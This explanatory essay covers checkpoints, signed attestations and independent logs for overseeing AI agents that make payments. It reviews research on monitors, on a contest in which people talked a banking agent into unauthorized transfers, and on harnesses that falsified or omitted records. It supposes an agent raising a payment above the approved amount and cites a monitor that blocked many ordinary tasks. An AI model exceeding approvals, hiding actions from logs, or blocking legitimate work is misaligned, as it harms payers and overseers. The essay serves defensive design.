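The agent then asks each party for its attestation. Each party checks the fact it is responsible for and signs a statement containing the result, the transaction's identifier and an expiry time, perhaps ten minutes away. The agent delivers the signed statements to the hub but cannot forge them, because it does not have the signing keys.

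The hub checks that all three signatures are genuine, that the identifiers match and that no statement is missing or expired. It then applies a fixed policy, which might permit the payment only if the goods have arrived, the bank details match and the manager has approved at least the amount requested. The same facts always produce the same decision, and the hub refuses anything the policy does not permit.

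If the policy permits the payment, the hub sends it to the bank or gives the agent a permission that works only for this payment. It then adds the decision and the evidence to a log in which every entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one. If someone changes an old entry, it no longer matches the fingerprint in the next entry, so an auditor can detect the change. The auditor can also check the signatures and apply the policy again.

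### When something goes wrong

Suppose the agent tries to pay $95,000 after the manager has approved $75,000. If the agent declares a new transaction, it receives a new identifier, and the hub rejects the old attestations because their identifiers do not match. But the agent might keep the old identifier and change only the amount. The identifier is a random number that does not depend on the amount, so the hub will catch the change only if it stored the original amount or if the manager's signed statement includes it. Otherwise, the $95,000 payment could pass with every signature valid.

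Zhao (2026) makes the same point about email in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. In an invented example, a firm promises that a person approves every external email. A user clicks to confirm an email in the agent's chat window, and the agent sends a document to a press address. The firm's separate authorization system has no approval for sending that document to that address. The click shows only that the agent's own software recorded a confirmation, so Zhao wants each approval to specify what it covers.

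If the finance manager is on holiday and no deputy can sign, the hub rejects the request because an attestation is missing, and the vendor has to wait. In Sure's version, the payment stays prepared but unsent. When the approval arrives, the system runs the request again and links the new decision to the earlier refusal. Holding the payment is right for security, but frequent delays would give the company a reason to add an emergency override, which would need its own protection.

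An attester that makes a mistake is more dangerous. If a fraudster has changed the vendor's bank details and the registry confirms them, the hub will send the money to the fraudster, because it can verify that the registry signed the statement but not that the statement is true. The log will help investigators find out who made the mistake, but it will not recover the money.

Having three attesters does not protect against this, because each confirms a different fact. If the registry misses 5% of fraudulent changes to bank details, the warehouse and the manager will not catch them, and the hub will miss the same 5%. A second check of the bank details that also missed 5% would reduce the figure to

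0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%,

provided the two made their mistakes independently. If both checks relied on the same database, the second might add nothing.

A true attestation can also go out of date. The vendor might change its bank details two minutes after the registry confirms them, and the hub would still accept the old attestation for another eight minutes. A shorter expiry time reduces this risk but makes it harder to collect every attestation before one expires.

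### How much of this people have tested

Salfeld-Nebgen built a proof of concept but reports no trials of how well it works. Sure uses the payment as an illustration, and Alglave and Cousot's results are mainly mathematical. The experimental evidence comes from simpler checkpoints that do not collect attestations from outside parties.

Palumbo and colleagues provide the best evidence on these checks, because they measured both how much harm their monitor prevented and how much useful work it blocked. On AgentDojo, a standard set of attacks, the monitor cut the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%. But the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed fell from 83.7% to 62.5%, a drop that many companies would find hard to accept. In simulated airline customer service, task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, perhaps because the monitor gave a reason when it blocked an action and agents could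 correct their mistakes.

These results come from tests in controlled settings. The formal guarantee also assumes that the monitor observes every relevant action, receives accurate information and has the right policy. A company that gets any of these wrong loses the corresponding protection.

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports on a public contest in which participants tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorized transfers. They succeeded in 74.6% of attempts under a permissive policy and in none of 879 attempts under a strict one. But the strict policy gave the agent no capabilities and a spending limit of $0, so it would have blocked every legitimate payment as well. The contest is good evidence that people could not talk their way past the checkpoint, but it does not show that the checkpoint could distinguish legitimate payments from unauthorized ones. Uchibeke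 founded the company that develops the system. The system's option to refer a request to a person existed only in the specification.

### Binding the agent and binding its operator

A company that runs its own hub can use it to restrain its agent but not itself, because the company writes the policy and decides whose signatures count. It can raise the approval threshold to $100,000, register a manager more likely to approve requests, or give the agent direct access to the bank. Uchibeke's system refuses requests it cannot check by default. The operator can reverse this setting, though the log records the change. Anyone who controls the software that runs the agent can bypass the check.

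This is often acceptable, because a company that loses its own money when an agent pays a fraudster has a good reason to leave the checkpoint on. It becomes a problem when other people bear the harm. A developer testing an agent's hacking skills might save a week by loosening its controls, while much of the risk falls on outsiders, such as Hugging Face in July 2026. The checkpoint still binds the agent in that case, but it doesn't bind the developer, who controls it.

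The operator cannot forge independent attesters' signatures, but it can ignore them unless whoever carries out the action also requires them. Suppose the company's bank refuses any payment above $50,000 without valid statements from an outside warehouse firm and an outside accountant. The bank will still refuse if the company switches off its own hub. But the company, as the bank's customer, could ask it to drop the requirement, so a rule that protects third parties needs a firmer basis, such as a law that binds the bank. Pharmacies work in roughly this way, since a pharmacist must refuse to supply a controlled drug without a valid prescription even if a clinic removes every check from its own software.

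When an agent acts entirely inside a developer's own data centre, there may be no outside party, such as a bank or pharmacist, who can refuse to go along with it. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) proposes linking each entry in the agent's log to a hardware measurement of the machine and having an independent party check that measurement. Outsiders could then learn whether the machine was running the approved software. The developer could still run other software, but would have trouble producing valid evidence for it.

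### Why someone else should keep the log

If an operator can switch off the checkpoint, outsiders need a record of when it did so. That record usually comes from the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

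A tamper-evident log does not solve this problem, because it protects only what someone put into it. Dai and colleagues made one harness falsify its records in 28 runs, either by leaving out a reply from the model or by inventing a sentence. The log's chain of fingerprints still looked valid every time. Records can also be incomplete without any deception. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, left some of the model's tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 runs because it had rejected those calls without recording them or the rejection.

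Zhao proves that an auditor cannot rely on such records alone. Suppose a company's log shows 200 payments, all approved. The log would look the same if the company had made a 201st payment without approval and left it out. An auditor with only the log therefore cannot confirm that the company approved every payment. The bank's records could reveal the missing payment, and a complete log of approvals from another independent source could then show that nobody had approved it.

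Dai and colleagues tested a second log, which a separate program wrote outside the harness. It recorded the messages to and from the model, the programs the agent started and the files it changed. They compared the two logs and detected 64 of 66 deliberate alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. Because an operator that controls both logs can rewrite both, the researchers also obtained the model provider's copies of 708 exchanges, which matched the second log exactly.

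The provider's copy is useful when a company rents a model from a developer. It is much less useful when a developer runs its own agents, because the operator and the provider are the same company. In that case, an auditor or regulator would need to receive each entry as the software writes it. This could expose confidential information, so Zhao recommends keeping only the details needed to check the claim, and limiting who can see them and for how long.

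An outside log-keeper could make it hard for a developer to switch off a checkpoint unnoticed, though it would not stop the developer from doing so. The checkpoint would also need to send the log a regular signal, perhaps once a minute, even when the agent is idle. Otherwise an outsider could not tell whether the checkpoint was disabled or the agent was idle.
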